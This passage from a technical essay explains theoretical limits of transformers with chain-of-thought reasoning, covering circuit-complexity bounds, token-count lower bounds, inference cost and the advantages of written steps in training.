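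*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) proves that transformers with polynomially many written steps can solve exactly the problems in P. They can therefore solve the P-complete problem that the recurrent network $R$ solves. If the number of written steps is proportional to $n$, they can solve only problems that a sequential machine can solve in $n^2$ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

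The depth bound still applies when a transformer writes out intermediate steps. Two-input circuits of depth $O(\log n)$ can compute one pass of a log-precision transformer. If a transformer could solve a P-complete problem by writing $\log^k n$ tokens, connecting the circuits for all the passes would give depth $O(\log^{k+1} n)$, and NC would equal P. So if NC differs from P, the number of tokens has to grow faster than any power of $\log n$. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves a related result, that no shallow computation can produce a chain of written steps that raises accuracy above what the transformer could achieve without it. In its experiments, small transformers tracked rearrangements of objects perfectly with their chains and did no better than chance when the chains were erased.

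The claim that transformers need written steps at all is usually conditional too, since it assumes that $\mathrm{TC}^0$ is smaller than the class in question. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), Chen and colleagues proved the first unconditional version for transformers with several layers in 2024. A transformer with $L$ layers and $H$ attention heads, each with $d$ numbers of $p$ bits, can't apply a certain sequence of functions from its prompt in a single pass if

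$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the left side is $2^{16}$. Even for a single layer, the theorem then applies only to prompts of at least $2^{256}$ tokens, so it has no consequences for real models.

### What written steps cost

A nonlinear RNN updates its state while it reads, but a transformer has to generate its steps one at a time. In the speed test by Mishra and colleagues, a transformer writing a single sequence produced 372 tokens per second. At that rate, writing one step for each token of a million-token input would take 45 minutes. In practice it would take longer, because each new token would have to attend to more than a million earlier ones.

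In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove lower bounds on the number of tokens a simplified transformer must write to solve some problems. Each time this model writes a token, only a fixed amount of information can pass from any earlier part of the text to the later part. Deciding whether a path joins two nodes of a graph, for example, takes a number of written tokens at least proportional to the number of edges. Since each token also attends to the growing text, they expect the total computation to grow at least with the square of the input length. When they tested GPT-5.2 on such problems, the number of reasoning tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the input length, and limiting the tokens reduced its accuracy.

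The same lower bound holds for deciding whether a list of bits contains more ones than zeros, which a single majority gate can do. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also points to evidence that transformers need written steps for parity and multiplication, both of which are in $\mathrm{TC}^0$. Circuit depth is therefore a poor predictor of when a transformer needs to write out its reasoning.

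Written steps have their main advantage over a nonlinear state during training. If the training text already includes the steps, a transformer can learn from all of them in parallel, because it doesn't have to generate them first. A nonlinear RNN has to compute its states in order, or with a method such as parallel Newton, even when the whole text is available. If the training text doesn't include the steps, the transformer has to discover them by generating its own attempts, which is sequential. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies this case for the task of following a chain of linked nodes. A single-layer transformer can represent the efficient step-by-step solution, but much longer solutions can get the same reward, and whether training finds the efficient one depends on the training examples.
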